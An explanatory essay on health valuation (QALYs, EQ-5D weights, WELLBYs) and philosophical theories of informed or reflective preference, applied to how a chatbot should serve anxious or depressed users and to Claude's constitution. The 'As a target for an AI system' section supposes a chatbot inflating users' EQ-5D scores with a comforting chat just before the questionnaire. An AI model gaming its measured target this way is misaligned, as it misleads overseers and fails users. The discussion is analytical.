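Health services have to choose between treatments with very different benefits, such as a hip replacement that helps someone walk, therapy that lifts their mood, or a cancer drug that gives them another eight months of life. Health economists compare these benefits on one scale, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), by finding out how much people would give up for better health. The same method could sum up the effects of a chatbot that left Daniel less anxious but also less active.

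### From a questionnaire to a QALY

The first step is to describe a person's health. The EQ-5D questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels for each, from 1 (no problems) to 5 (the worst), giving 3,125 possible states. Daniel can walk and wash normally and has no pain, but he has moderate trouble with his usual activities and is severely depressed, so his state is written as 11314.

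The second step is to give each state a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. In the time trade-off, an interviewer asks people to choose between t years in the state and a shorter time, x, in full health, and varies x until they can't decide. If a year's value is its weight, the two options are equal when t × weight = x × 1, so:

weight = x / t

People who are indifferent between 10 years with depression and 6 in full health therefore give depression a weight of 0.6.

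In the standard gamble, the choice is between staying in the state for certain and taking a treatment that brings full health with probability p and otherwise kills. The gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, so at the point of indifference:

weight = p

Someone who would accept at most a 40% risk of death to escape depression also gives it a weight of 0.6. The two methods often give different weights. A cautious person might accept at most a 10% risk of death, which implies a weight of 0.9, yet be willing to give up four distant years of life.

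Weights can be negative for health states that people consider worse than death. In the survey behind Britain's first EQ-5D weights, people who judged a state this way imagined spending the first part of a ten-year period in it and the rest in full health. If they considered eight years in the state followed by two in full health equal to immediate death, the state's weight would be −0.25, because 8 × (−0.25) + 2 × 1 = 0.

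The EQ-5D-5L describes 3,125 health states, too many to ask any one person about. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026), a team interviewed 1,200 members of the public about 102 of these states and used a statistical model to estimate weights for the rest. The resulting weights, called a value set, range from −0.567 to 1.

The last step is to multiply each weight by the time spent in the state and add up the results. A treatment that raises Daniel's weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for two years yields (0.8 − 0.6) × 2 = 0.4 QALYs.

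### Whose preferences count

Suppose the 0.6 came from members of the public imagining depression, and patients living with it rate it at 0.75. The same treatment would then yield (0.8 − 0.75) × 2 = 0.1 QALYs. If it costs £4,000, the cost per QALY rises from £10,000, which NICE would normally accept, to £40,000, which it normally wouldn't. This assumes that patients agree with the public about the treated state. If they rated the treated state higher too, at 0.9, the gain would be 0.3 QALYs, because it depends on the difference between the two ratings.

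NICE uses the public's preferences to value health. In *Using Happiness to Value Health* (2011), the economist Paul Dolan compares this to insurance, since anyone might fall ill and can have a view beforehand about which risks matter most. Members of the public also have less to gain than patients from exaggerating one illness, but patients know what the illness is like.

For physical conditions, patients usually give higher weights than the public does, as in the example. In *QALYs versus Experience* (2008), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a study of colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. People with a colostomy were in about as good a mood as healthy people. People whose colostomy had since been reversed remembered that period as terrible, and in a time trade-off they rated the loss of quality of life twice as large as current patients did.

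Depression seems to reverse the usual pattern. In *Do individuals with and without depression value depression differently?*, Papageorgiou, Vermeulen and colleagues (2015) gave written descriptions of depression to 1,268 Dutch adults, 200 of whom had PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more. The average time trade-off weights were as follows.

| Depression described as | People with depression | People without depression |
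|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.693 | 0.776 |
| Moderate | 0.653 | 0.709 |
| Severe | 0.604 | 0.659 |

Only the gap for mild depression was statistically significant. The researchers expected stigma, lack of empathy or depressed people's harsh view of themselves to explain it, but none of these did. *Time trade-off health state utility values for depression* (Balázs, Erdősi and colleagues, 2022) combined several such studies and also found lower weights among depressed respondents, by about 0.13.

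Lower weights from patients don't always make treatment look better. On the Dutch figures, curing mild depression for two years yields 0.61 QALYs with depressed people's weights and 0.45 with everyone else's. Turning severe depression into mild depression for two years yields 0.18 with depressed people's weights and 0.23 with the others'. Depressed people saw less difference between severe and mild depression, so their preferences favour a treatment that cures over one that only helps. (The differences between severity levels were small in both groups, so this second comparison is fragile.)

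These studies also asked people about descriptions of depression, which may not match their own experience of it. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public mostly agreed about hypothetical states, though patients gave lower weights than the public in time trade-offs. When patients valued their own health, they gave higher weights than the public. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* notes that the evidence of lower weights for mental illness comes from hypothetical states. Daniel might therefore rate a description of depression lower than his neighbour does, but rate his own life higher than either of them would predict.

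### Decision utility and experienced utility

Asking patients instead of the public still means asking about preferences. Kahneman distinguishes decision utility, which economists infer from what people choose, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad life feels as people live it. This resembles the distinction between wanting and liking that Kirk and colleagues applied to chatbots. QALYs measure decision utility. Kahneman thinks that a healthy person who is asked how many years of life they would give up to avoid blindness is really reporting how much they fear it.

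Fear is a poor guide partly because people who are asked about an illness focus on it. They imagine a patient who is thinking about it too, and overlook the meals, jokes and arguments about politics that fill most of a patient's day. Kahneman calls this the focusing illusion. People adapt to paraplegia largely because they stop attending to it, and within a month of the injury they are in a reasonably good mood more than half the time. Asking patients instead doesn't remove the illusion, because the question reminds them of a condition they often forget.

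Depression and chronic pain are exceptions, because both continue to occupy a person's attention. The public may therefore overestimate how much paraplegia worsens a person's life and underestimate how much depression does. That would fit the Dutch results, although the study didn't test this explanation.

Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health*, conclude that decision utility is unlikely to reveal much about what illness is like, and that economists should develop measures of experience. Most economists who want to satisfy preferences require them to be informed. Dolan, who later developed the argument, defines an informed preference as one that correctly predicts how the options will turn out for the person. Under that definition, someone has to measure how the options turn out, and could then use the results to value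 health without asking anyone to imagine an illness.

Dolan valued health by life satisfaction, using data from the British Household Panel Survey, in which the same people reported their health and satisfaction in 1999 and 2004. On a scale from 0 to 1, satisfaction was about 0.15 lower at the worst level of mental health than at the best. The differences were 0.10 for vitality, 0.09 for physical functioning and 0.05 for pain. When people say in surveys how many years of life they would give up for better health, or what risk of death they would accept, physical functioning and pain matter at least as much as mental health. Valuing health by satisfaction would therefore move money towards mental health care.

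The result deserves some caution. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of a permanently gloomy personality, but someone who feels low on the day of the survey may give lower ratings to both their mental health and their life. Unlike a question about climbing stairs, a question about feeling depressed also overlaps with one about life satisfaction.

### Experience and memory

Researchers who measure experience must decide whether to trust people's memories of it. Kahneman's colleagues asked patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. One patient was in pain for eight minutes and another for 22, with more time at every level of pain. Afterwards, the first patient remembered the procedure as worse than the second did, because it had ended at a painful moment. In general, patients' later ratings depended on the average of the worst moment and the last, and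 hardly at all on how long the pain lasted.

Memories like these also influence choices. In another experiment, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer. When asked which trial to repeat, up to 80% chose the longer one, even though it caused more pain overall.

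Kahneman once thought that these people were mistaken, and that the best measure of an experience was its quality at each moment added up over time. By the time of the lecture, he thought that both the experience and people's judgement of their lives mattered. The two are only loosely related, with a correlation of about 0.4. He concluded that no single number can express the value of a state of health, and that policymakers should collect several measures and take responsibility for weighing them.

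### What adaptation can hide

Critics of experience-based measures worry that a contented patient may still have lost something important. Someone who can no longer walk may enjoy most days as much as before, partly because they have given up hoping to travel or return to their old job. If contentment were all that counted, a wheelchair ramp or a treatment that restored mobility would have little value. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of arguments about whose valuations to use, quotes the philosopher Jonathan Wolff on the "happy slave", who prefers slavery but still has interests that slavery damages. Other writers in the review suspect that some patients can't bear to admit how ill they are.

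Adaptation can also be an achievement. People learn new skills, find new interests and stop caring about things that never mattered much to them, and it would be insulting to tell them that their lives are worse than they think. In the wider debate about adaptive preferences, philosophers consider whether such contentment reflects a good life or lowered expectations.

Patients' choices suggest that happiness isn't all they care about. *Thinking about it* notes that people are often willing to give up many years of life to escape conditions to which they seem to have adapted. Its survey of 1,173 Americans linked this willingness to how often and how intensely they thought negatively about their health. These people may be under the focusing illusion, overestimating how much a condition affects their happiness because they are thinking about it. But people who can't walk, for example, may also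 want to walk for reasons that have little to do with their mood.

*Distinguishing between experienced utility and remembered utility* argues that people care about the order of good and bad moments as well as their sum, and that policymakers should sometimes respect this. Someone who recovers slowly from depression may reasonably prefer that course to the same number of good and bad days in reverse order.

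### Hausman's case against using preferences

In *Valuing Health* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Hausman criticises the use of preference surveys to value health, on the grounds that they measure the wrong thing. Hausman does not object to preferences in general, and in *Hedonism and welfare economics* (2010) defended them over happiness as a measure of welfare.

The argument depends on Hausman's distinction in *Valuing health* between the private and public value of a state of health. The private value depends on the goals a person has already chosen. A violinist who loses the use of a finger loses a career, while a singer with the same injury may lose very little. A health service allocating public money should use the public value, which depends on the whole range of activities and goals that matter to people. On this measure, the two injuries are equally bad. Hausman assesses public value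 by how much a state limits people's activities and how much suffering it causes.

Hausman's measure handles adaptation well, because it counts being unable to walk as a limitation even if the person is cheerful about it. Daniel's depression would count both as suffering and as a limitation, because he can't concentrate or see his friends. The measure also avoids relying on the answers of people who may have thought about a condition for only a few minutes.

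Somebody still has to decide how much suffering is as bad as losing the ability to work, and surveys give the public a say. Without them, an official who thought physical independence mattered more than peace of mind could build that opinion into the measure without anyone noticing. Hausman's objection is stronger against treating survey answers as final than against consulting people.

### Measures for mental health

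The EQ-5D has only one question about mental health, which combines anxiety and depression. A team at the University of Sheffield developed an alternative, Recovering Quality of Life (ReQoL), with the help of people who use mental health services. Its short version asks ten questions about the past week, on topics such as hope, loneliness, self-confidence and trust in other people. These topics are much closer to what Zimmerman's outpatients said they meant by recovery. Researchers have since attached QALY weights to some of the ReQoL questions, but the weights come from time trade-offs with the public. ReQoL therefore describes mental illness better without settling whose preferences should determine the weights.

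A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, removes the trade-off altogether. It is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year:

WELLBYs = change in life satisfaction × years × number of people

If treatment raises Daniel's life satisfaction from 4 to 6 for two years, he gains 4 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury has accepted the measure in its guidance on public spending since 2021. WELLBYs can include benefits outside health, such as a better marriage, and Dolan's survey results suggest that they would give mental illness more weight than QALYs do.

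But a person's idea of a 6 can change. Kahneman describes German data in which women's life satisfaction rose around the time of their marriage and then fell back. Their joy may have faded, or they may have come to expect more from life, although Kahneman thought the evidence favoured fading joy. A patient whose standards rise with recovery might report the same score as before. Using WELLBYs to value longer life also requires an extra assumption, because a satisfaction score of 0 doesn't mean that life is as bad as death.

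### What NICE does now

On 27 August 2026 NICE adopted Rowen and colleagues' value set. NICE's *Modular update* (2026) argues that the old value set, from the 1990s, no longer reflects what people in the UK care about. The new one gives more weight to anxiety and depression, and to usual activities. NICE requires it when assessing the cost per QALY of medical technology, so it could affect a therapy app that applies for NHS funding.

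The change doesn't clearly help mental health care. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) reran the calculations behind 39 earlier decisions with the new weights. The QALY gain rose in all 17 decisions about cancer drugs, by an average of 12.5%, but fell in all 11 decisions about other treatments that improve life without prolonging it, by an average of 37.5%.

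The reason is that the new weights are higher and closer together. Suppose treatment moves a patient from a state weighted 0.4 to one weighted 0.7, and the new weights for those states are 0.6 and 0.8. The yearly gain from treatment falls from 0.3 to 0.2 QALYs, while a drug that gives someone an extra year with the untreated illness now adds 0.6 QALYs rather than 0.4. Most treatments for depression improve life more than they prolong it, so their measured benefit could also fall. But none of the 11 decisions concerned depression, and anxiety and depression count for more in the new weights, which might offset some of the loss.

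In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. NICE acknowledges that the change may disadvantage some disabled people. Its committees can accept other measures, possibly including ReQoL, if there is evidence that the EQ-5D works badly for a condition.

The weights also vary with the survey that produced them. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied two EQ-5D-5L value sets to the same questionnaires. People in very bad health scored an average of 0.24 with the new UK weights and 0.31 with an earlier set for England. There is no independent standard for judging which is right.

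### As a target for an AI system

A chatbot trained to raise users' EQ-5D scores could inflate them with a comforting conversation just before users fill in the questionnaire, and better weights couldn't correct for that. The EQ-5D could be even easier to inflate this way than the PHQ-9, because it covers only the current day and the PHQ-9 covers two weeks.

Kahneman's earlier idea of adding up experience over time handles Ruth's case better. Suppose, for illustration, that reassurance lowers her distress from 8 to 2 out of 10 for half an hour and then leaves it half a point higher for the next 16 waking hours. The relief removes 6 × 30 = 180 point-minutes of distress, and the after-effect adds 0.5 × 960 = 480. On these figures the reassurance does more harm than good, although nobody has established that it has any such after-effect. Her memory would mislead her, because she would remember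 the reassuring conversation as more pleasant than a supportive one that left her at 5. The worst and last moments would average 5 in the reassuring conversation and 6.5 in the supportive one.

Collecting enough reports to do this calculation would be intrusive, and repeated questions about Ruth's anxiety might draw her attention back to it. Occasional reports on a whole day would be less of a burden. Kahneman and colleagues developed a method in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. A company could randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot and compare these ratings, without asking about every conversation.

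QALYs and WELLBYs have a clearer use for a health service deciding which chatbot to pay for, or whether to spend the money on therapists instead. Economists designed them for such choices, where one budget has to serve many people with different needs. Paul Dolan explicitly leaves out private decisions, in which people's own preferences have more authority. Hausman's public values have a similar limit, because he deliberately excludes the goals an individual has chosen.

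A chatbot talking to Daniel is helping him with a private decision. If it aimed to raise his EQ-5D score, it would weigh his anxiety against his usual activities according to the average answers of 1,200 members of the public. He might prefer to stay somewhat anxious and get back to work, and the average preference of strangers is a poor reason for a chatbot to steer him towards anything else.

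## What people would endorse on reflection

If strangers' preferences are a poor guide to what a chatbot should do for Daniel, it could follow his own, but it would have to choose among them, because people want incompatible things and want some of them by mistake. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which of a person's desires deserve authority. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt favoured desires that survive repeated exposure to the facts. In a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), Peter Railton considered what a perfectly informed version of a person would want for them. In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt separated what people want from what they want to want. In a 2018 book, Valerie Tiberius presented a theory of value fulfilment that starts from what matters to someone over the long term.

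| Account | What goes in | What the procedure corrects | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive psychotherapy (Brandt) | A desire for something for its own sake | Ignorance, false beliefs and faint awareness of known facts | The desire, if it survives, or whatever replaces it |
| Fully informed adviser (Railton) | A person's character and circumstances | Missing knowledge, weak imagination and faulty reasoning | What the adviser would want the person to want |
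| Second-order desires (Frankfurt) | Competing desires, and a wish about which should win | Any gap between the desire that wins and the one the person wants to win | A will that the person accepts as their own |
| Value fulfilment (Tiberius) | What the person cares about, in feeling and in judgment | Values that clash with each other or with the person's feelings | Values to live by, with standards of success |

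### Brandt's test

In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett describes Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy", a procedure that no therapist practises. The person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. Only facts and logic may influence the person's desires. Brandt ruled out rewards, evaluative language, the prestige of an expert and even induced relaxation, because any of these could introduce someone else's values. He counted a desire as rational unless it would disappear under this procedure.

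The test applies to things people want for their own sake, but Ruth wants reassurance mainly as a way to feel safe, so she can first ask whether it works. If she kept vividly in mind at eleven o'clock that last night's relief was gone by morning, she might lose interest in reassurance. She would still want not to have a tumour, however much she learned.

A chatbot that ran the test literally would give Ruth the reassurance she craves, because the most relevant fact about her headache is that it is almost certainly harmless, and the chatbot would repeat that fact vividly every night. In *Emotional Processing of Fear*, Foa and Kozak (1986) describe fear as a structure in memory that works like a program for escaping danger. They argue that many therapies for anxiety change this structure through some form of exposure to the feared situation. If so, Ruth's craving might persist whatever facts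 a chatbot told her, but still respond to treatment.

Under Brandt's test, the craving would then count as rational. Sennett objects that the same would be true for the compulsive eater who knows the dangers and the alcoholic who has already lost a family and a job. Brandt accepted this consequence, noting that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that nothing extinguishes them. He could also point out that "rational" is a weak label here, because it doesn't imply that Ruth would be irrational without the craving. Sennett suggests a third category, "non-rational", for desires that the facts neither weaken nor strengthen. That seems right for Ruth, since a craving's resistance to evidence is no reason to endorse it. According to the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the test actually separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones. That distinction would be useful to a therapeutic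 system, but the test doesn't draw it reliably, because stubborn compulsions pass.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raised a different problem, that facts have no single ideal presentation. A chatbot could tell Ruth what proportion of headaches like hers turn out to be harmless, or it could describe one patient whose headache was not. Both would be true, but they would affect her desires in opposite ways, so whoever chooses the presentation partly determines what she ends up wanting. A defender of Brandt could present the facts in several ways and trust only the desires that stay the same each time, which would settle fewer questions but more safely.

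### Railton's adviser

Railton imagines that a person, A, becomes A+, who reasons faultlessly and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. A+ then says what A+ would want to want if about to take A's place. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even knowing that Lonnie would find them unappealing.

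Ruth-Plus knows that there is no tumour and doesn't need reassurance herself. But she has to choose for Ruth, who will be frightened at eleven o'clock and won't know what Ruth-Plus knows. Ruth-Plus would know whether reassurance prolongs the anxiety and whether Ruth would abandon a strict rule on the second night. If Ruth would, it might be better to advise her to cut down on reassurance slowly.

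Nobody can consult Ruth-Plus, but Railton also describes how people learn what is good for them without an adviser. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to buy some 7-Up and feels better. After several such trips he wants clear liquids whenever he is ill, perhaps without knowing why. Railton expects this kind of learning to make people better judges of their own interests than others usually are, though less so when the link between a choice and its results is indirect.

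Milk soon made Lonnie feel worse, whereas reassurance makes Ruth feel better within minutes, and any harm comes too late for her to connect it with the chatbot. Trial and error would therefore strengthen her craving for reassurance. Railton's argument, like the case for trusting users' ratings, is much weaker when effects are slow.

### Wanting to want

Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who wants a drug, wants not to take it, and wants to act on the second desire. Frankfurt calls that last kind of desire, about which desire to act on, a second-order volition. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote his view that people exercise freedom of the will in making their will conform to such volitions. Ruth resembles the unwilling addict, so a chatbot that helped her keep to her daytime resolution would help her have the will she wants. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes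 a "wanton" as someone who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which prevails. Some nightly users may be like that, and a chatbot shouldn't treat their lack of objection as approval.

Ruth's wish to stop is itself a desire, and it may come from shame, so it is unclear why this higher desire should speak for her. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that Frankfurt could answer this only by appealing to a still higher desire, and so on without end, or by stopping arbitrarily. According to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt conceded that his early talk of "decisive" commitment was obscure. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later papers put more weight on whether people identify wholeheartedly with a desire. A chatbot could look for signs of that in Ruth, such as whether she says she wants to stop on several calm afternoons and has no urge to take it back.

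Frankfurt (2005) also warned that dividing oneself in this way threatens wellbeing, because it makes people less spontaneous and exposes them to psychological disorders. If a chatbot reminded Ruth every night of the person she wanted to be, she might become anxious and ashamed.

Frankfurt was explaining free will, and his theory doesn't say that people's second-order volitions are good for them. Someone with anorexia may be hungry and want never to act on that hunger, in which case the second-order desire supports the illness. Most observers would probably say that the real person wants to eat, and research described on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests why. When somebody rejects one of their own desires, people tend to count it as part of the person's "true self" if they think it is good, but not if they think it is bad. They may be right about anorexia, but they reach that conclusion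 by judging the desire. A developer who disapproves of late-night reassurance could just as easily believe that the real Ruth wants to stop.

### Value fulfilment

Tiberius, in *Books & Papers*, sums up the theory as the view that lives go well to the extent that people succeed in what matters to them emotionally, reflectively and over the long term. Ruth might list her health, sleep, being someone her sister can rely on, and not living in fear. She wouldn't list reassurance, although it eases her fear for an hour or so. The best policy would fulfil most of these values over the years, and it might well include a quick answer on the night before an important interview.

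People set their own standards for success, and the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Ask a Professor* notes that these can change. If Ruth thinks being healthy means having no unexplained symptoms, she will fall short most weeks. She might gain more from a looser standard, such as looking after herself sensibly, than from any answer about her headache. The University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* describes a later version of the theory, in which people must also realise their values through their own agency. In that version, a chatbot that reduced Ruth's anxiety without her involvement would provide only part of what well-being requires.

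Tiberius's book is largely about how friends can help each other. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the practical difficulties it raises, such as knowing enough about a friend and dealing with the friend's mistakes, arise for any theory of wellbeing. They are worse for a chatbot, which knows only what Ruth types, mostly late at night.

### Whether there is one informed self

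*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle, 1999) describes a series of increasingly extensive corrections to people's desires. In one example, a man wants a wrench because he falsely believes that it will do a job, so getting it won't help him. Another person has never heard an opera but would love it, and a third is too shy to enjoy performing but could get over it. Each correction seems reasonable, but the later ones change the person's experience and character. The series ends with an ideal observer who has considered life from every temperament and outlook the person could acquire, and it is unclear why anyone should care what such an observer wants. Noggle's solution is to rely on the central concerns that make people who they are.

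According to a review by Norlin (1995), Connie Rosati (1995) raised two objections to the idea of a fully informed adviser. First, the adviser needs emotional capacities that the person may lack in order to understand every option, so the person may not care what the adviser thinks. Second, such an adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, unlike choosing between ice cream flavours, means choosing which sensibilities to have. Anyone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that they had no independent personality from which to prefer one.

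*Against utilitarianism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, summarises a related argument by David Sobel (1994). Suppose the adviser has to live each possible life to know what it is like. If the adviser lives them one after another, memories of the earlier lives change the later ones. After decades of calm, for example, the adviser couldn't experience Ruth's headache with Ruth's fear. Amnesia between lives avoids this, but the adviser may then judge the same life differently from inside different lives, with no obvious way to decide which judgment is correct.

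*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a simpler case. If a person marries, they will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and wish they were single. If they stay single, they will relax their standards and wish they were married. Ruth might face the reverse. If she has treatment, she may be glad of it. If she doesn't, she may come to see nightly checking as sensible vigilance and be glad she went without treatment.

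David Enoch (2005) asked why anyone should correct desires at all. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right. Sobel explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that, on subjective theories, the right sort of desires make things good for people rather than merely detecting what is good. A defender of those theories can answer Enoch that information helps people to want a thing as it really is. If Ruth wants lasting calm and mistakenly believes that reassurance provides it, correcting that belief serves her own desire.

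Several replies lower the demands on the adviser. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes ordinary conditions in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Other writers covered in the LessWrong discussion accept a rough ranking of lives, or think an adviser can know enough about a life without living it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati that people's ideals already motivate them, so an adviser can take into account who they hope to become.

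These replies don't show that everyone's possible lives can be completely ranked, but Ruth doesn't need such a ranking to choose between two ways of spending the next few months. She can try one of them for a week.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) challenge even this modest kind of correction. Behavioural economists often try to "purify" preferences by working out what people would choose if they made no errors of reasoning. Infante and colleagues say that this assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a fallible human being, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one. They imagine somebody with ordinary feelings and perfect reasoning choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. This person might still want cake more when it is at the front of the counter. There would be no mistake to correct and no "true" preference to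 find, and the same could be true of Ruth's days and nights.

Still, some mistakes are easy to identify without assuming an inner agent. If Ruth thinks that one more answer will settle the matter, her own experience shows that she is wrong. Once she has corrected such beliefs, she may still want different things at different hours. She then has nothing more to discover by reflecting, and has to decide which preference will take priority.

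### When illness shapes the reflection

Ruth can decide during her calm afternoons, but Daniel's depression lasts all day. Suppose he tells a chatbot that he has thought carefully about therapy and would rather not bother. He isn't agitated, he knows how many patients improve, and his reasoning is sound if he is right that he won't improve.

More facts may not help, because hopelessness affects what people can imagine. Andrew MacLeod and colleagues (1997) asked people who had recently harmed themselves what they were looking forward to and what they were dreading. These people thought of fewer good things than others did, but no more bad ones. If Daniel is similar, he can't imagine the information as vividly as Brandt's test requires, and he may not notice that anything is missing. Extra reflection could even make him worse, since Susan Nolen-Hoeksema's research linked rumination, or dwelling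 on one's distress and its causes, to longer and deeper depression.

Many depressed people can still judge for themselves. Linda Ganzini and colleagues (1994) asked older hospital patients with depression which life-sustaining treatments they would want, then asked again after treating the depression. Most of those who recovered gave much the same answers, but a group who had been more severely depressed and more hopeless now clearly wanted more treatment. So a chatbot has reason to be cautious about decisions that depend on hopelessness, such as Daniel's about therapy, and much less reason to doubt his views on how he likes to be spoken to. It could ask what he wanted before he became ill, or what he thinks on better days, though people who have been ill since their teens may have no earlier view to consult.

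Anorexia is a harder case because it can change what people value as well as what they expect. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten young women with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and some of their parents, publishing the results from 2003 onwards. The patients generally understood their illness and did well on a standard test of capacity to make treatment decisions. But being thin could matter more to them than almost anything else, including staying alive. Some regarded anorexia as part of who they were and weren't sure who they would be without it.

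A patient's desire for thinness could pass most of the philosophers' tests. She already knows the facts, so Brandt's procedure may not change the desire. She may also want to have it, which would meet Frankfurt's test. Tiberius can object that pursuing thinness crowds out friendship, education and whatever else she values, but this argument weakens as she comes to value those things less. Railton's adviser might see a recovered future in which she is glad to have eaten, though she could reply that this only shows treatment would change her.

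Tan and colleagues proposed that some values are pathological because they come from the disorder. Critics worry that doctors could apply the label to any value they dislike. A value's origin can't be enough to make it pathological, since grief and parenthood also change what people care about, and nobody discounts a mother's love because it began with childbirth. Better evidence that a value is pathological would be that it appeared with the illness, went away with recovery, and now seems alien to the person who held it. Starvation also affects the mind directly. Many of the 36 healthy male volunteers in the Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944–45 became depressed and obsessed with food during six months on about half their normal diet. This is a reason to give more weight to what a patient with anorexia says once she is eating again.

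Ten interviews can't establish how common such values are, and a chatbot can't work out where one user's values came from. It doesn't have to. If a dangerously underweight woman asks for a plan to lose more, the danger is reason enough to refuse, however carefully she has thought about it. Reflective endorsement therefore needs a limit that comes from clinical outcomes. (Whether she may refuse treatment is a separate matter, for which the law has its own tests.)

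### Preferences that fit the options

People who aren't ill can also stop wanting what they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when it shifts to match the available options through a process the person doesn't control, unlike deliberately learning to love what one has. One sign of adaptation is that the preference reverses when the options improve. Daniel says he no longer cares about seeing his friends, and a chatbot could gently test whether this preference is adaptive by offering to help him write to one of them.

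Martha Nussbaum (2000) describes malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water but apparently did not feel wronged until they learned from a government programme that life could be different. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction is a poor measure of how people are doing, and proposes a list of capabilities, such as bodily health and friendship, that everyone should have a real opportunity to exercise. Because the list concerns opportunities, it would support telling Daniel what treatment can achieve, even if he has stopped asking, but not pushing him into treatment.

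Serene Khader (2011) thinks that helpers are too quick to assume that deprived people can't think for themselves. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, developed in bad conditions, and would not have developed in better ones. Someone with such a preference may still be making a sensible bargain. A person who talks to a chatbot every night because of a year-long wait for therapy may value therapy as highly as any clinician. A shorter wait would help this person, but correcting their preferences would achieve nothing. Khader advises helpers to find out why people have a preference before trying to change it, and a chatbot is at least well placed to ask.

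### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and is also used in training them. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should consider what users immediately want, but also their deeper goals, unspoken preferences, autonomy and wellbeing. It accepts reliance on Claude of the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

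If Ruth has told Claude that she wants to stop asking, Claude has a good reason under the constitution to change how it responds. If she hasn't, the guidance is mixed. Askell and colleagues want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds value and not out of compulsion, and by the thirtieth night Ruth looks compelled. But they also want people to leave feeling better off, as she does every time, and they criticise overcautious answers to medical questions. A sensible reading is that Claude should answer plainly on the first night and mention the pattern once it develops, if it can remember earlier conversations.

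The phrase "would endorse on reflection" doesn't specify how much information and reflection are enough, a point on which Brandt and Railton differ. What a person endorses can also conflict with their long-term flourishing. For example, a widower who has thought it over might prefer talking to Claude in the evenings to joining a club. He endorses his reliance on Claude, but he might flourish more with human company. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to give weight to his flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", but don't say whether his flourishing or his endorsement should take priority.

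Anthropic's constitution for Claude deliberately leaves open how to judge what a person would endorse on reflection. Anthropic argues that rules fail in cases nobody foresaw, and that a model that learned always to recommend professional help, even when that didn't serve the person, might come to care more about covering itself than about helping. It suggests that Claude draw instead on common wisdom about what makes someone a good presence in another person's life, by which flattery, fostering isolation and moralising are all faults. It acknowledges that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. A user may not be able to tell from the text what Claude will do, and an auditor would struggle to say whether it had done the right thing.

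The rules on honesty are firmer. Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive, even with a white lie. It therefore couldn't promise Ruth certainty that no one has, or pretend to be helping her fully while holding back. It could openly decline to discuss tumours again tonight, though.

### Asking and inferring

Claude's constitution, like most of the philosophical accounts, relies on what a person *would* endorse, but only actual endorsement gives consent. A chatbot that holds back reassurance because a user asked it to isn't being paternalistic. If it has only guessed that she would agree, it is steering her for her own good without her consent, even if the guess is correct.

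Suppose that on a Sunday afternoon, after the chatbot has explained the theory about reassurance and the gaps in that theory, Ruth sets a rule. For two weeks, the chatbot will answer her once each evening and, if she asks again, remind her of the rule. At eleven on Tuesday night, she tells it to forget the rule. Her Sunday decision justifies keeping to the rule that night, because she made it for this situation. That justification doesn't extend to questions about new symptoms, and it ends if she cancels the rule on Wednesday afternoon.

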